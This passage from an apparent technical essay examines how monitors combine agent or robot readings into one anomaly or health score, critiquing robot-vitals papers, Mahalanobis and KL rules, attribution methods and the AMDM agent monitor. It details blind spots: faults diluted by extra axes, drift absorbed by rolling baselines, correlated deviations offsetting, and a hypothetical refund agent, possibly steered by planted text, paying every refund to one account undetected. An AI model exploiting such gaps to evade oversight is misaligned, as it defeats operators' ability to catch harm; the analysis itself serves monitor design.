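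The team set the other constants from preliminary trials and experience with several robots. They did not check whether robots with a value of 0.7 get into trouble in 70 percent of cases, so the values they call probabilities are better described as expert ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Unusual readings and worrying readings

Z-scores also put different quantities on one scale, but they measure how unusual a reading is. A suffering function expresses how worrying somebody considers it. This choice can change the result before anyone touches the combining formula. Suppose the shop converts each of the refund agent's z-scores with an S-shaped function like those for the robot:

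- *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−2(*z* − 3)))

The function gives 0.12 for a z-score of 2, 0.5 for 3 and 0.88 for 4.

| Case | z-scores | Values of *s* | Average *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: many calls, many tokens | (2, 2, 0) | (0.12, 0.12, 0.00) | 0.08 |
| B: many calls, few tokens | (2, −2, 0) | (0.12, 0.00, 0.00) | 0.04 |
| C: many refused requests | (0, 0, 4) | (0.00, 0.00, 0.88) | 0.30 |

The three cases had the same average absolute z-score of 1.33. Case C now stands out because the curve makes one large deviation count for far more than two moderate ones. Case B now scores lowest because the function treats low token use as harmless. That is reasonable for token use alone, but it hides the odd combination that made case B interesting.

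Another drawback of an S-shaped function is that it flattens out, so 8 refused requests and 80 both score almost exactly 1. Their z-scores would be 6 and 78. The flattening does stop one broken sensor from dominating the total, which some designers will want.

### A health score that improves as the robot gets worse

Ramesh and colleagues next combine the five values into *P*, the overall probability of suffering:

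- *P* = η Σ P(suffering | *v*) P(*v*)

Here P(*v*) is the probability of observing vital *v*, which the paper sets to 1 for simplicity, and η is a constant that keeps the result between 0 and 1. *P* is then the plain average of the five values. The paper leaves other ways of combining them to future work.

The last step turns *P* into "robot health", summed over the time steps in an interval:

- *H* = Σ *P* log *P*

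This is meant as the negative of information entropy, a measure of uncertainty or surprise, so that surprising trouble lowers the score. But uncertainty is also low when the robot is nearly certain to be suffering. Health falls as *P* rises to 1/e, or about 0.37, where the derivative of *P* ln *P*, ln *P* + 1, is zero. It then rises again, returning to zero, its best possible value, at *P* = 1.

In a single time step, a robot with a 5 percent probability of suffering scores −0.15 and one with a 95 percent probability scores −0.05. The second robot counts as the healthier of the two. The effect is easiest to see if each vital is either perfect (0) or as bad as possible (1):

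| Vitals at their worst, out of five | *P* | Health in one time step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.32 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.31 |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.18 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

A robot that fails on every vital gets the same score as one in perfect condition. A threshold on this score would restrict a robot with one or two problems and might lift the restriction once it had four or five.

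### What the experiments found

The score nevertheless did well in both of the paper's experiments. In the first, a simulated Husky drove itself from one point to another under ten conditions, with 15 trials each. Rough ground covered up to 40 percent of the course, and in some conditions the team added noise to the laser scanner for seven seconds. With neither, the robot took 40 seconds on average and its mean health was −0.7. With both, mean health fell to between −1.22 and −1.48. The rank correlation between mean health and completion time was −0.93, where −1 would mean that lower health always went with a longer time.

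The second experiment used a real robot, with 14 trials at each of three levels of difficulty. The correlation was −0.77. At the two harder levels, the robot had to cross a tile wrapped in high-friction rubber, and it failed to finish 5 of those 28 trials. When it got stuck or failed, its health dropped below −1.4.

This robot had no inertial measurement unit, the sensor that registers tilting and jolts, so the team left out jerk and calculated health from the other four vitals. They take the result as evidence that the framework can cope with the loss of a vital. It is weaker evidence than they suggest, because they also removed rough ground, the hazard that jerk was meant to detect, from the course to keep the robot from tipping over.

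The score reverses at 0.37 but still tracked completion time closely, probably because *P* seldom went far above 0.37. This is an inference that Ramesh and colleagues did not test. For example, a robot on the real course that has stood still for four seconds might have a progress value of 0.71, a speed value of 0.90 and the other two vitals near zero. Its *P* would be 0.40, close to the point where health is lowest. The scanner noise lasted only five to seven seconds, so it seldom had time to add to other problems, and the jerk function as printed would have kept the average even lower in simulation.

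The reported figures fit this explanation. With natural logarithms, one time step can lower health by at most 0.37, so a value of −1.48 must be a sum over at least five steps. If it is five, a constant *P* of 5 percent would produce the −0.7 of the easy runs, and a *P* of 16 percent would produce −1.48. With more steps, both percentages would be lower. On this reading, the experiments stayed in the range where health falls as *P* rises, and they provide little evidence about a robot with several serious problems at once. If progress, speed, localisation and scanner noise all reached their worrying ranges for long enough, *P* could pass 95 percent, and the robot would score about as well as one whose *P* is below 1 percent.

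The correlation is also partly built in. Two of the vitals measure whether the robot is moving and getting closer to its goal, and a robot that does neither will finish late whatever the other three show. The paper compares health with completion time but not with a simpler measure such as average speed, so it does not establish that five measures work better than one.

The monitor also did not restrict the robot, which drove itself at the same level of autonomy throughout both experiments. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold could trigger a recovery routine or a human takeover, but they leave building this to later work.

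### Later versions

The same researchers soon changed the formula. *Model Predictive Control of the Degree of Automation Optimizing Robot Health* (Braun, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) defines health as the integral of 1 − *P* over a recent period. Over four seconds, a robot with a constant *P* of 5 percent scores 3.8 and one with 95 percent scores 0.2, so the reversal is gone. The paper does not mention the reversal, and its stated reason for the change is that entropy made the score fluctuate too much. *Robot Health Indicator* (Ramesh, Englund and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot test of a coloured health bar based on the 2022 framework. Three of the eight participants thought the colours sometimes failed to match the robot's state, though the reversal is only one possible cause.

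Braun and colleagues used the new score in a simulation to switch control of a robot between a human and the robot's own software. Their system predicts the robot's health a few seconds ahead under each controller and hands control to the one with the better predicted health. It uses three of the five vitals (progress, jerk and scanner noise), with their functions retuned to the test course. *Model Predictive Degree of Automation Regulation for Mobile Robots Using Robot Vitals* (Braun, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) describes a related simulation that uses the same three vitals and also retunes their functions.

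A set of axes should include a general one that measures the result of the robot's actions, because it can respond to causes that nobody listed. In one part of the course, the robot's software malfunctions and slows it to 30 percent of its maximum speed, although the ground is flat and the scanner works. The malfunction affects progress towards the goal but not jerk or scanner noise, and the system gives control to the human. The demonstration makes the method look better than it is, though, because the system had a perfect model of the robot and the human, including the malfunction.

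*Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems* (Ramesh, Braun and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which people supervised a simulated robot that could change its level of autonomy. Fourteen participants remained after one was excluded for a technical error. The new controller divided the route into areas and looked up the average health that earlier simulations had recorded for each kind of difficulty under manual and autonomous control. It then chose the control mode with the better average, which the participant could override. Compared with the planner-based controller of Chiou and colleagues, it led to fewer conflicts over control and a better user experience, but there was no significant difference in total time. The controller switched autonomy on the basis of stored health averages, which the researchers had matched to areas by hand, so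 the study did not test a threshold on live readings.

*Robot triage and variable autonomy for Human-Robot teaming* (Ramesh, 2025) extends the framework to one operator with several robots, where the problem is to decide which robot needs help first. In the experiments, task performance was better and the overall risk of robot failure was lower when the interface gave the operator cues about which robots needed attention.

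Swinton and colleagues adapted the method for a six-wheeled planetary rover. Their four vitals are forward acceleration, the rate of change of the distance to the target, turning rate, and the rate of change of the voltage sent to the motors. Voltage is useful because it can reveal a fault even when the rover's path looks normal. If one wheel stops, for example, the control system may hold the course by driving the motors differently.

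Swinton and colleagues tested two faults on simulated Martian terrain, each on a straight and a winding path: a heading sensor with an error of 10 degrees and a front wheel that stops turning. The rover's health score fell clearly when either fault began, but recovered once the control system had corrected for the fault, even though the fault was still there. They count this as an advantage because the rover can continue its mission, but it also means that a rover with a broken part can have a good score. Planned turns can also disturb the score, a weakness that showed up on the winding path. A separate fault detector uses the health score to adjust how large a residual in heading or speed it tolerates.

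The rover's health score has a reversal of its own. It uses the entropy of two outcomes, faulty and not faulty:

- *H* = 1 + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*)

This equals 1 when *P* is 0, falls to 0 when *P* is 0.5 and rises back to 1 when *P* is 1. A rover with a 5 percent probability of degraded performance and one with a 95 percent probability both score 0.71.

Even without this problem, the vitals would barely register a halted rover. The distance function gives 0.5 only when the rover is moving away from its target at 0.1 metres per second, and it gives 0.12 when the rover is stationary. The other three axes measure change, and nothing is changing once a halted rover's voltage has settled. Its health would be about 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a rover driving normally. A count of seconds spent standing still, like the one in the original robot vitals, would detect the halt.

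### Case D: a hazard with no axis

A better scale or formula cannot help if no axis measures the behaviour that changed. In case D, the refund agent handles each request in the usual way but sends every refund to the same account. The cause may be an attacker's instruction or a bug in how the agent fills in the payment form. Tool calls, tokens and refused requests all stay at their expected values, so the three z-scores are zero, and so is any measure that combines them.

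| Hazard | Tool calls | Tokens | Refused requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent repeats a lookup that returns nothing | Rise | Little change | No change |
| Planted text sends it after other customers' records | May rise | May rise | Rise |
| Agent pays every refund to one account | No change | No change | No change |

A table of this kind is a quick way to test a set of axes before using it. Each row is a hazard, and a row with no expected change on any axis marks a gap. The method only works for hazards that somebody has written down, and people who list hazards tend to think of failed tasks. They could miss Case D, which looks like a long series of successes. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about robots, which may complete a task while violating policy or using a capability they should not use. The proposed benchmark covers seven areas, including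 unauthorised use of capabilities, recovery from failure, safety after software upgrades and the completeness of audit records. Qin and colleagues do not claim that the seven are exhaustive, but a designer can use them to look for missing rows.

The shop could add an axis for the number of the last 100 refunds that went to the most common account. If that number is normally 2, with a standard deviation of 1, it reaches a z-score of 3 at five refunds, when several customers would already have lost their money. A rule that a refund must go back to the account that paid would stop the first wrong payment. The shop can state this requirement in advance, so the rule should come first. The axis remains useful where the rule needs exceptions, such as closed accounts, though every added axis also affects how well the combined number detects faults on the others. The new axis would detect only wrong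 refunds that collect in one account. If the agent sent each refund to a different wrong account, the count would stay at or below its expected value.

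## Combining several deviations into one number

The refund agent's readings in cases A, B and C have the same average absolute z-score, 1.33, but a different combining rule may separate them. Four common rules work on the z-scores of a single reading, here *z*₁ for tool calls, *z*₂ for tokens and *z*₃ for refused requests:

- weighted sum = *w*₁|*z*₁| + *w*₂|*z*₂| + *w*₃|*z*₃|
- largest absolute z-score = max(|*z*₁|, |*z*₂|, |*z*₃|)
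- Euclidean distance = √(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + *z*₃²)
- Mahalanobis distance *D* = √(*z*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*z*), where *z* is the list of z-scores and *R* the matrix of correlations between the axes

In the refund agent's case, calls and tokens have a correlation ρ of 0.8 and refusals are independent of both, so the Mahalanobis formula reduces to

- *D*² = (*z*₁² − 2ρ*z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²)/(1 − ρ²) + *z*₃²

| Rule | A: many calls, many tokens | B: many calls, few tokens | C: many refused requests |
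|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, all weights 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Largest absolute z-score | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Euclidean distance | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.11 | 6.32 | 4.00 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 4.4 | 40.0 | 16.0 |

The weighted sum would single out case C if the shop gave refused requests a larger weight. But no weights can separate A from B, because their absolute z-scores are identical. Any rule that discards the signs before combining has this problem, including the largest z-score and the Euclidean distance.

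Setting a threshold on the largest z-score is the same as setting that threshold on each axis separately. The largest z-score ignores all the other axes, so it ranks a reading with three z-scores of 2.9 below a reading with one z-score of 3 and two of zero. The Euclidean distance counts every axis and gives large deviations more influence, since one z-score of 4 adds as much to the sum of squares as four z-scores of 2. Like the plain average, it counts a long task almost twice.

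### Why case B is the strangest

An agent that makes 28 calls, two standard deviations above normal, usually reads more text too. With a correlation of 0.8, the expected token count rises by 0.8 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra calls, so at 28 calls it is 66,000 rather than 50,000. Once the number of calls is known, the standard deviation of token use also falls to 6,000, which is √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 times its original value.

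Case A's 70,000 tokens are 4,000 above this expectation, or 0.67 of the smaller standard deviation. Case B's 30,000 tokens are 36,000 below it, or six times that standard deviation. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the squared z-score for calls plus the square of this number of standard deviations, which gives 4 + 0.4 = 4.4 for case A and 4 + 36 = 40 for case B.

If the readings follow a normal distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution, which is the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal values. Its 99 percent limit for three axes is 11.3. Case A passes, while B and C exceed the limit. *Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) describes the 97.5 percent limit as common. That limit is 9.3 here and gives the same results for all three cases.

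If ordinary readings follow a normal distribution, about 22 percent of them would be at least as far out as A, one in 900 as far as C, and one in 90 million as far as B. Real measurements seldom follow a normal distribution that far from the average, so we can conclude only that a reading like B is very rare. It is not necessarily dangerous, since a new tool could be the cause.

*A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) prefers the Mahalanobis distance to the Euclidean for the same reason, in a monitor for agents that learn from rewards. The monitor keeps a separate mean and covariance matrix for each action the agent can take, measures the distance to the closest of these, and compares it with a chi-square limit. (A covariance matrix holds the spread of every axis and how the axes vary together.)

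### What the Mahalanobis distance costs

Taking correlation into account means that the combined number can fall when one axis moves further from its expected value, which never happens with the other three rules. An agent that makes 28 calls and reads an ordinary 50,000 tokens has a squared distance of 11.1, just under the limit. If it reads another 20,000 tokens, the squared distance falls to 4.4, even though no axis has moved closer to normal. The two deviations partly offset each other because extra calls are less surprising when the agent also reads extra text. An agent stuck in a loop that happens to fetch long pages would therefore look like case A.

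The Mahalanobis distance also depends on an estimated correlation, ρ. For z-scores of 2 and −2, the squared distance is 8/(1 − ρ), which is 40 when ρ is 0.8 and 160 when ρ is 0.95. Case B would pass at any correlation below about 0.3.

A few bad readings in the baseline can greatly distort the score. Suppose one baseline reading in twenty is exactly like case B, perhaps because the agent was already getting stuck now and then. The estimated correlation drops to 0.5, the estimated spread of both axes grows slightly, and a later case B scores 12.7. If one reading in ten is like case B, the later case scores 7.2 and passes. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser therefore call for estimates that resist outliers. A popular one, the minimum covariance determinant, uses only the subset of readings that lie most tightly together. This method would help the shop if loops were rare in the baseline, but if loops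 made up most of the baseline, they would form the tight subset.

### Comparing whole distributions

The four rules above judge one reading at a time. A monitor that collects a batch of tasks can instead compare the distribution of recent behaviour with the baseline distribution, using the KL divergence. In the earlier example of the refund agent's tool mix, order lookups, policy checks and payments moved from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 50, 10 and 40 percent. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the recent distribution *Q* from the baseline *P* is

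- KL(*Q*‖*P*) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) = 0 − 0.11 + 0.28 = 0.17

In the opposite direction, KL(*P*‖*Q*) is 0.19. The measure is not symmetric, so a designer has to choose one direction and use it consistently. The total is never negative, although individual terms can be, as the one for policy checks is.

A monitor can add such divergences over several kinds of behaviour, such as the tool mix, the length of replies and the sizes of refunds:

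- total = *w*₁KL(*Q*₁‖*P*₁) + *w*₂KL(*Q*₂‖*P*₂) + …

Since no divergence is negative, a normal mix of tools cannot offset abnormal refund sizes. Each term also belongs to one named distribution, so it is easy to see which distributions raised the total.

However, the sum ignores correlations between the quantities. If the average of a normally distributed quantity shifts by *z* standard deviations and its spread stays the same, its KL divergence is *z*²/2. Summing these divergences gives half the squared Euclidean distance between the old and new averages, measured in standard deviations. The KL divergence between the joint distributions, which accounts for correlations, would be half the squared Mahalanobis distance.

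The difference can be large. If the correlation between calls and tokens flipped from 0.8 to −0.8 while each kept its usual average and spread, the sum of the two separate divergences would be zero, but the joint divergence would be 3.6. However, estimating a joint distribution takes far more data, because the monitor has to estimate how often every combination occurs.

Batches also have to be large enough. For an unchanged agent, the KL divergence for three tools exceeds about 0.05 in only 1 percent of batches of 100 independent tool calls, so the value of 0.17 is clear evidence of a change. For batches of 20, the 1 percent threshold is about 0.23, so the same change would go undetected. Cases A, B and C have no KL divergence because each is a single reading, which has no distribution to compare.

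| Rule | Takes correlation into account | Can one axis offset another? | Can an operator trace it to an axis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of absolute z-scores | No | No | Yes, each term belongs to one axis |
| Largest absolute z-score | No | No | Yes, but only to the worst axis |
| Euclidean distance | No | No | Yes, through the squares |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | Yes, if both deviate in the usual combination | Only after a decomposition |
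| Sum of separate KL divergences | No | No | Yes, to one distribution |

In a weighted sum, good readings can cancel bad ones if the monitor adds z-scores with their signs, so that a good reading counts as negative. Taking absolute values prevents this.

### Extra axes dilute a fault

After case D, in which every refund went to one account, the shop considered adding more axes. Each new axis would bring its own random variation, so the limit on the total would have to rise to keep false alarms at 1 percent. A fault that affects only one existing axis would then be harder to detect, because it would add no more to the total than before.

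The size of this effect is easy to calculate for independent, normally distributed axes, where the Mahalanobis and Euclidean distances are the same. If a fault shifts the average of one axis by four standard deviations, the squared distance follows a noncentral chi-square distribution (the chi-square for values whose average has moved) with noncentrality 4² = 16. The table shows the chance that a single reading crosses the limit when the monitor uses this distance and when it uses only the largest z-score. Both methods have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per reading.

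| Axes | Limit on squared distance | Detected by distance | Limit on largest z-score | Detected by largest z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.3 | 82% | 2.93 | 86% |
| 12 | 26.2 | 54% | 3.34 | 75% |
| 50 | 76.2 | 21% | 3.72 | 61% |

With 50 axes, the distance misses this fault in about four readings out of five. The average absolute z-score does even worse, because the fault raises it only from its normal value of 0.80 to 0.86, while random variation has a standard deviation of 0.09.

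At 21 percent per reading, the monitor has about a 90 percent chance of detecting a lasting fault within ten independent readings, but a single disastrous action may give it only one reading.

The largest z-score performs better here because the fault is on one axis. If the same total deviation is spread over 12 axes, so that each shifts by 1.15 standard deviations, the distance still detects it 54 percent of the time and the largest z-score 16 percent. A sensible design can run both tests, with slightly higher limits to offset the extra false alarms. It can also leave out axes that no plausible hazard would change, since these only add noise.

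### Tracing the total back to an axis

An operator who sees only that the squared Mahalanobis distance has reached 40 cannot tell which variables to check. On control charts, this squared distance is called T². *All statistics and graphs for T² Chart*, a help page for the statistics package Minitab, warns that a T² alarm does not show which variable, or combination of variables, caused it. Minitab therefore also reports each variable's contribution.

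If the axes are uncorrelated, each one contributes its squared z-score to the squared distance. Statisticians have proposed several ways to divide the squared distance among correlated axes, and these give different results. A reading of 32 calls, 60,000 tokens and 2 refusals has z-scores of 3, 1 and 0 and a squared distance of 14.4, which is above the limit of 11.3.

In 1995, Mason, Tracy and Young proposed splitting T² into independent parts. One part is the squared z-score for calls, which is 9. The other measures tokens against what 32 calls would predict, as in the explanation of case B, and contributes 5.4. An equally correct split starts with tokens, giving 1.0 for tokens alone and 13.4 for calls measured against what the token count would predict.

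Mayrhofer and Filzmoser use Shapley values, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players, to avoid choosing an order. The monitor starts with every axis at its expected value, switches the axes to their actual readings one by one, and records how much each switch changes the squared distance. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each axis. Switching calls first raises the squared distance from 0 to 25, while switching them after tokens raises it from 2.8 to 14.4. The contribution of calls is the average of these two increases, 18.3.

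By the same calculation, tokens contribute −3.9. The value is negative because high token use partly explains the high number of calls, which makes the reading less unusual. This may confuse an operator who expects each contribution to be a positive share of the total, but it shows where one measurement offsets another, which the total alone does not.

Calculating the average directly with 50 axes would require 2⁴⁹ combinations for each axis. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser prove that the average simplifies, so that the contribution of axis *k* is its z-score multiplied by the *k*th entry of *R*⁻¹*z*. The monitor already computes these products to get the distance, so the split adds almost no computation.

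They also derive contributions for pairs of axes. In case B, the combination of calls and tokens accounts for 35.6 of the 40, and each axis alone for 2.2. The operator would therefore look for something that breaks the usual link between calls and text, such as a lookup that returns nothing.

Setting an axis to its expected value gives the same distance as leaving it out only if that axis is uncorrelated with the others. The 2022 preprint overstates this advantage of the method by claiming it without that condition. With tokens left out, 32 calls have a squared distance of 9. With tokens set to 50,000, the squared distance is 25, because that many calls would usually come with more text. Part of the 18.3 therefore comes from a reading that was never taken.

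In *Evaluating the Contributions of Individual Variables to a Quadratic Form*, Garthwaite and Koch (2016) accept that there is usually no single best way to split the total among the axes. They replace the correlated axes with uncorrelated ones that stay as close as possible to the originals. Each original axis's contribution is the square of the value on the matching new axis, so it is never negative.

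| Method | Tool calls | Tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts, calls first | 9.0 | 5.4 | 14.4 |
| Independent parts, tokens first | 13.4 | 1.0 | 14.4 |
| Shapley values | 18.3 | −3.9 | 14.4 |
| Closest uncorrelated axes | 13.9 | 0.6 | 14.4 |

All four splits rank calls first, so an operator using any of them would investigate calls first. The splits differ most on tokens, whose contribution ranges from −3.9 to 5.4.

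Garthwaite and Koch also suggest replacing strongly correlated axes with combinations that have a clear meaning. For the refund agent, the sum of the two z-scores measures how big the task was, and their difference measures how many calls the agent made relative to the amount of text. Case A's distance of 4.4 comes entirely from the sum, and Case B's distance of 40 entirely from the difference. The contribution of refused requests stays the same in every case. Operators can understand this split without knowing any game theory.

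A recent extension can also locate a deviation in time. *Explainable Outlier Detection for Multivariate Functional Data* (2026) treats each measurement as a curve and attributes parts of the deviation to particular axes and stretches of time. For a long agent task, this could show that the number of calls became abnormal only in the last few minutes.

### Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring

Shukla combines most of these pieces in his monitor for software agents, Adaptive Multi-Dimensional Monitoring (AMDM). It handles about 15 metrics in five steps:

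1. Convert each metric to a rolling z-score.
2. Combine the z-scores into five axis scores: capability and efficiency, robustness and adaptability, safety and ethics, human-centred interaction, and economic and sustainability impact.
3. Compare each axis score with its own exponentially smoothed average, and flag the axis if the gap exceeds a set multiple of the score's rolling standard deviation.
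4. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of the five scores from their running mean, using a running estimate of their covariance matrix.
5. Flag a joint anomaly if this distance exceeds 15.1, the 99 percent chi-square limit for five axes, and start a countermeasure or a human review.

The per-axis check in step 3 makes an alarm easy to trace, and the joint check in steps 4 and 5 can catch odd combinations, such as a sudden gain in efficiency with a drop in safety. Shukla reports that the monitor adds less than 3 percent to the running cost of the agents' work. The rolling baselines weaken the monitor because they absorb slow drift, and two other details also weaken it.

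The smoothed average in step 3 already includes the newest score, with a weight of 0.25 by default, so the gap is only three quarters of the jump from the previous average. If the operator sets the multiple at 3, a sudden jump has to reach four standard deviations to trigger a flag on that axis.

Step 2 can also dilute a fault before the Mahalanobis distance is computed. Shukla gives no formula for this step, but suppose each axis score is the plain average of three independent metrics. A shift of four standard deviations on one metric then becomes a shift of 2.3 standard deviations on its axis. The joint test would detect it in 18 percent of readings, compared with 48 percent if the test took all 15 metrics as separate inputs. Changes within an average can also cancel out if some metrics improve while others get worse.

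Shukla tested the method on simulated streams of agent activity, such as modernising software and writing credit-risk memos. He injected four types of anomaly: goal drift (agents departing from their specification), safety violations, negative user feedback and sudden increases in cost. The first two columns of results below are for goal drift, averaged over ten runs, and the last is for all four types together.

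| Method | Time to detection | False alarms | False alarms when detecting 95% of anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on each metric | 12.3 s | 4.5% | 18.6% |
| Smoothed axis averages only | 9.8 s | 2.8% | 12.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance only | 10.1 s | 3.1% | 10.4% |
| AMDM | 5.6 s | 0.9% | 7.5% |

In this simulation, AMDM was 6.7 seconds faster at detection than fixed limits. The two detection times have standard errors of 0.9 and 1.4 seconds, so the difference is too large to be chance.

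The low false-alarm rate calls for more caution because Shukla does not report what share of goal-drift anomalies the monitor caught at a false-alarm rate of 0.9 percent. Catching 95 percent of all anomalies would raise the rate to 7.5 percent, or 75 false alarms per 1,000 harmless readings. That is still better than the alternatives, but it would interrupt a busy agent often.

It is also unclear how AMDM could be faster than both of its components and have fewer false alarms than either. If it raises an alarm whenever either test does, it can be faster than each test alone, but it cannot have fewer false alarms. Waiting until both tests agree can reduce false alarms but cannot make it faster than either test. The components must therefore have used different settings when they ran alone, which Shukla does not explain, and some of the advantage may come from those settings rather than from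 combining the tests.

The text and the results do not quite match either. Shukla writes that AMDM detected anomalies between 2.3 and 3.9 seconds sooner than fixed limits did, across the anomaly types. But it detected goal drift 6.7 seconds sooner and, by his figures, safety violations 7.5 seconds sooner (4.2 seconds instead of 11.7). He also says that three standard anomaly detectors did worse than AMDM when conditions changed, but gives no figures for them.

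AMDM calculates how much each axis contributes to an alarm. According to Shukla, capability and robustness contribute most when an agent's goal drifts, and safety and human-centred interaction contribute most when it violates safety rules. This is the pattern an operator would hope for. However, he does not specify how he divided the combined number among the axes, and different methods can give different contributions when the axes are correlated.

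All these results come from a single author, who designed the monitor and the anomalies and also chose the limits for the competing methods. The injected anomalies have clear beginnings and known causes, which real ones may lack. Shukla also collected 8,400 events over two weeks from an assistant that office workers used, and two people labelled the anomalies with high agreement. These events would have been the best test of the method, but the preprint reports no separate result for them. Shukla has since published the work in a journal.

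## Choosing weights, and whether good values may offset bad ones

With equal weights, the weighted sum gives the refund agent's cases A, B and C the same score, 1.33. Suppose the shop gives refused requests a weight of *w* and divides the rest between tool calls and tokens. Cases A and B then score 2(1 − *w*) and case C scores 4*w*, so C ranks first if *w* is above one third and last if it is below. Somebody has to choose *w*, and that choice determines whether a threshold singles out the agent that keeps asking for access it does not have or the one with a long order history. Using the Mahalanobis distance does not avoid the choice of weights, because it takes implicit weights from the spread and correlations in the baseline.

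### Where weights come from

Economists have long had the same problem with indices that rank countries on innovation or competitiveness. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) calls all weights value judgements, including those that come from a statistical model.

Equal weighting is the most common choice. It is easy to explain, but the OECD warns that it can disguise a lack of knowledge or agreement. The result also depends on how the designer groups the axes. If the shop put calls and tokens in one category and refusals in another, then weighted the categories equally, refusals would carry half the weight instead of a third.

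Equal weights also count a long task almost twice, because it uses both more calls and more tokens. Reducing the weights of correlated axes can correct this, but the OECD advises against relying on correlation alone. In its example, an index of how ready firms are for online business, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet the two may describe different aspects of adoption. Calls and tokens are a similar pair, because a monitor can detect that case B is unusual only if it measures both.

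Experts can also set the weights, for example by each distributing a fixed budget of points among the axes. The OECD considers this method workable for at most 10 to 12 indicators, a limit that the Agent Stability Index just meets and Shukla's 15 metrics exceed. If the experts disagree, equal weights can serve as a compromise. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by the psychologist Robyn Dawes, describes a dispute in Denver over police ammunition. Policymakers could not agree how to weigh stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders, so two researchers weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that was better than the existing one on all three. An option that is better on every axis scores higher under any positive weights, so the choice of weights matters only when each option is better on some axes and worse on others.

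Inverse-variance weighting gives each axis a weight of 1/σ², where σ is its standard deviation. This is the best choice when the axes are independent, noisy measurements of the same quantity, such as several estimates of a robot's position. That justification doesn't apply to axes that measure different things. Z-scores already include a milder version of this weighting, because dividing by σ makes one refused request count as much as four tool calls. But how much an axis normally varies has little to do with how harmful a deviation on it is. If a new group of customers caused more harmless refusals and σ rose from 1 to 2, case C's z-score would fall from 4 to 2, while an attack on customer records would be as harmful as before. The OECD adds that weighting by data quality can favour whatever is easy to measure.

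A fourth source of weights is the cost of harm. Suppose a tool call costs the shop 1 cent and 10,000 tokens cost 10 cents. The shop estimates that one refused request in 50 comes from an attack that costs $500 on average, so the expected loss is $10 per refusal. One standard deviation then costs 4 cents per task for calls, 10 cents for tokens and 10 cents for refusals. Case A costs an extra 28 cents per task and case C an extra 40. Case B saves 12 cents, because it saves more on tokens than it spends on additional calls. These figures correctly estimate the shop's costs, but using them as weights would make an agent stuck in a loop look better than a normal one. The weight on refusals also depends on two guesses, the share of refusals that come from attacks and the average cost of an attack, and doubling either guess doubles the weight.

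Finally, a designer with enough labelled failures can fit the weights, for example by regression. According to Dawes, fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per variable to predict new cases better than equal weights do. A 12-axis index would therefore need 180 to 240 labelled cases. If one task in 100 fails, a random sample of 240 tasks would contain only two or three failures, so the designer would have to collect failures deliberately. Fitted weights also reflect only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

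### The case for simple weights

Dawes compares equal and fitted weights in several studies of human judgement. The numbers below are correlations with the true outcome, and the last column shows how fitted weights did on cases not used to fit them.

| Prediction | Cases | Variables | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in patients | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
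| First-year grades of graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of students by their teachers | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the judges in every study, and fitted weights did better than equal ones only in the study with 861 patients. Even random weights did about as well as formulas that imitated the judges, as long as each weight had the right sign.

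This is because different weights often produce nearly the same ranking. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and on the same scale, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80. If *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.8, like the refund agent's calls and tokens, the two sums have a correlation of 0.98. The exact weights therefore matter less than choosing sensible axes and knowing which direction is bad on each.

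This result holds only if the designer standardises the variables first and a higher value on each variable predicts a higher outcome whatever the values of the others. Case B breaks the second condition, because low token use is harmless in most tasks but suspicious when the agent has made 28 calls.

A high correlation between two indices is also less reassuring for a monitor than for a university choosing students. For the two sums with a correlation of 0.80, if *X* and *Y* follow a normal distribution, fewer than four in ten of the readings in the top 1 percent on one sum are also in the top 1 percent on the other. Alarms based on the two sums would therefore often flag different readings, even though the sums give similar results for ordinary readings.

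Critics of this work objected in 1978 that correlation does not measure how serious different mistakes are. Dawes replied that most of the decisions in question are comparative, and that a university with a fixed number of places, for example, only needs to rank its applicants. His reply does not apply to a monitor, which has to make an absolute decision about whether to restrict a particular agent now.

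His findings still justify starting with equal weights when labelled failures are scarce. The designer can then follow the OECD's advice on sensitivity analysis and recompute the results under other plausible weights. If a case triggers an alarm under some weights but not others, as case C does, the designer should decide deliberately how the monitor should treat it.

### Importance and rate of exchange

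Suppose the shop considers refused requests twice as important as the other two axes and chooses weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is the rate at which the total exchanges one deviation for another:

- standard deviations on axis *j* that count as much as one on axis *k* = *w*ₖ/*w*ⱼ

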